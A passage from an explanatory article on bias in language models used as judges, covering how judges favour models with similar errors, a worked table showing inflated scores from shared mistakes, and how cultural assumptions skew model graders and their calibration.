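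One judge, the largest of three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias extended to similar models outside the judge's own family.

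These are correlations, and nobody has made a model less similar to a judge while keeping its abilities the same. Shared mistakes could be a simple explanation for the bias, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 71 models on the Helm leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

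Now suppose a judge's own answers serve as the answer key for 100 questions. The judge is right on 80 and the model it grades is right on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The model gets credit for the 55, plus every shared mistake:

| How often their wrong answers match | Judge's score for the model | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance) | 60 | 60 |
| 60% (average pair on Helm) | 64 | 60 |
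| 97% (two closely related Llama models) | 70 | 60 |

If the weaker model grades the stronger one instead, it still gives a score of 64, although the stronger model's true score is 80. Kim and colleagues found in real data that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Both studies also found that better models make more similar mistakes. That is worrying if companies rely more on model graders as models improve. Shared training could explain the similarity, but there are other possible causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. And if the answer key is wrong on a question, two strong models that both give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake.

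Kim and colleagues also tested a judgment with no definite right answer, which is closer to predicting opinion. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For two typical models from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ones correlated at about .65. Some of that correlation is the artefact Cronbach found in the 1950s, because both gaps are measured from the same human rating. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of .5.

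### Graders and culture

The tests of model judges mostly used exam questions, where an answer key can expose the judge's mistakes. For questions of taste or manners, the only key is what people in a given place think. Suppose a chatbot and its judge both give the usual American answer 90% of the time on the 30 divergent items from the made-up test of 100 questions. Even if their errors are independent, their answers will match on 82% of the items, so the judge will approve about 25 of the chatbot's 30 answers, while raters in the other country would approve three.

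The survey in five countries also used a model as a judge. GPT-4o classified the values expressed in the 21 models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested its accuracy on the answers they had shown to people. It was 80% accurate in both Hindi and English for traditional versus secular values, and 88% accurate in Hindi and 89% in English for survival versus self-expression. But the researchers had chosen the correct labels themselves, based on the English originals. The check shows that GPT-4o can recognise what an American team considers a traditional answer after the answer is translated into Hindi. Indian readers might classify the same answers differently.

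Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against reliable answers for every model it grades. For a chatbot meant for use in India, those answers would have to come from Indians. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM's ratings this way, to calibrate model judges to a more diverse pool of raters.
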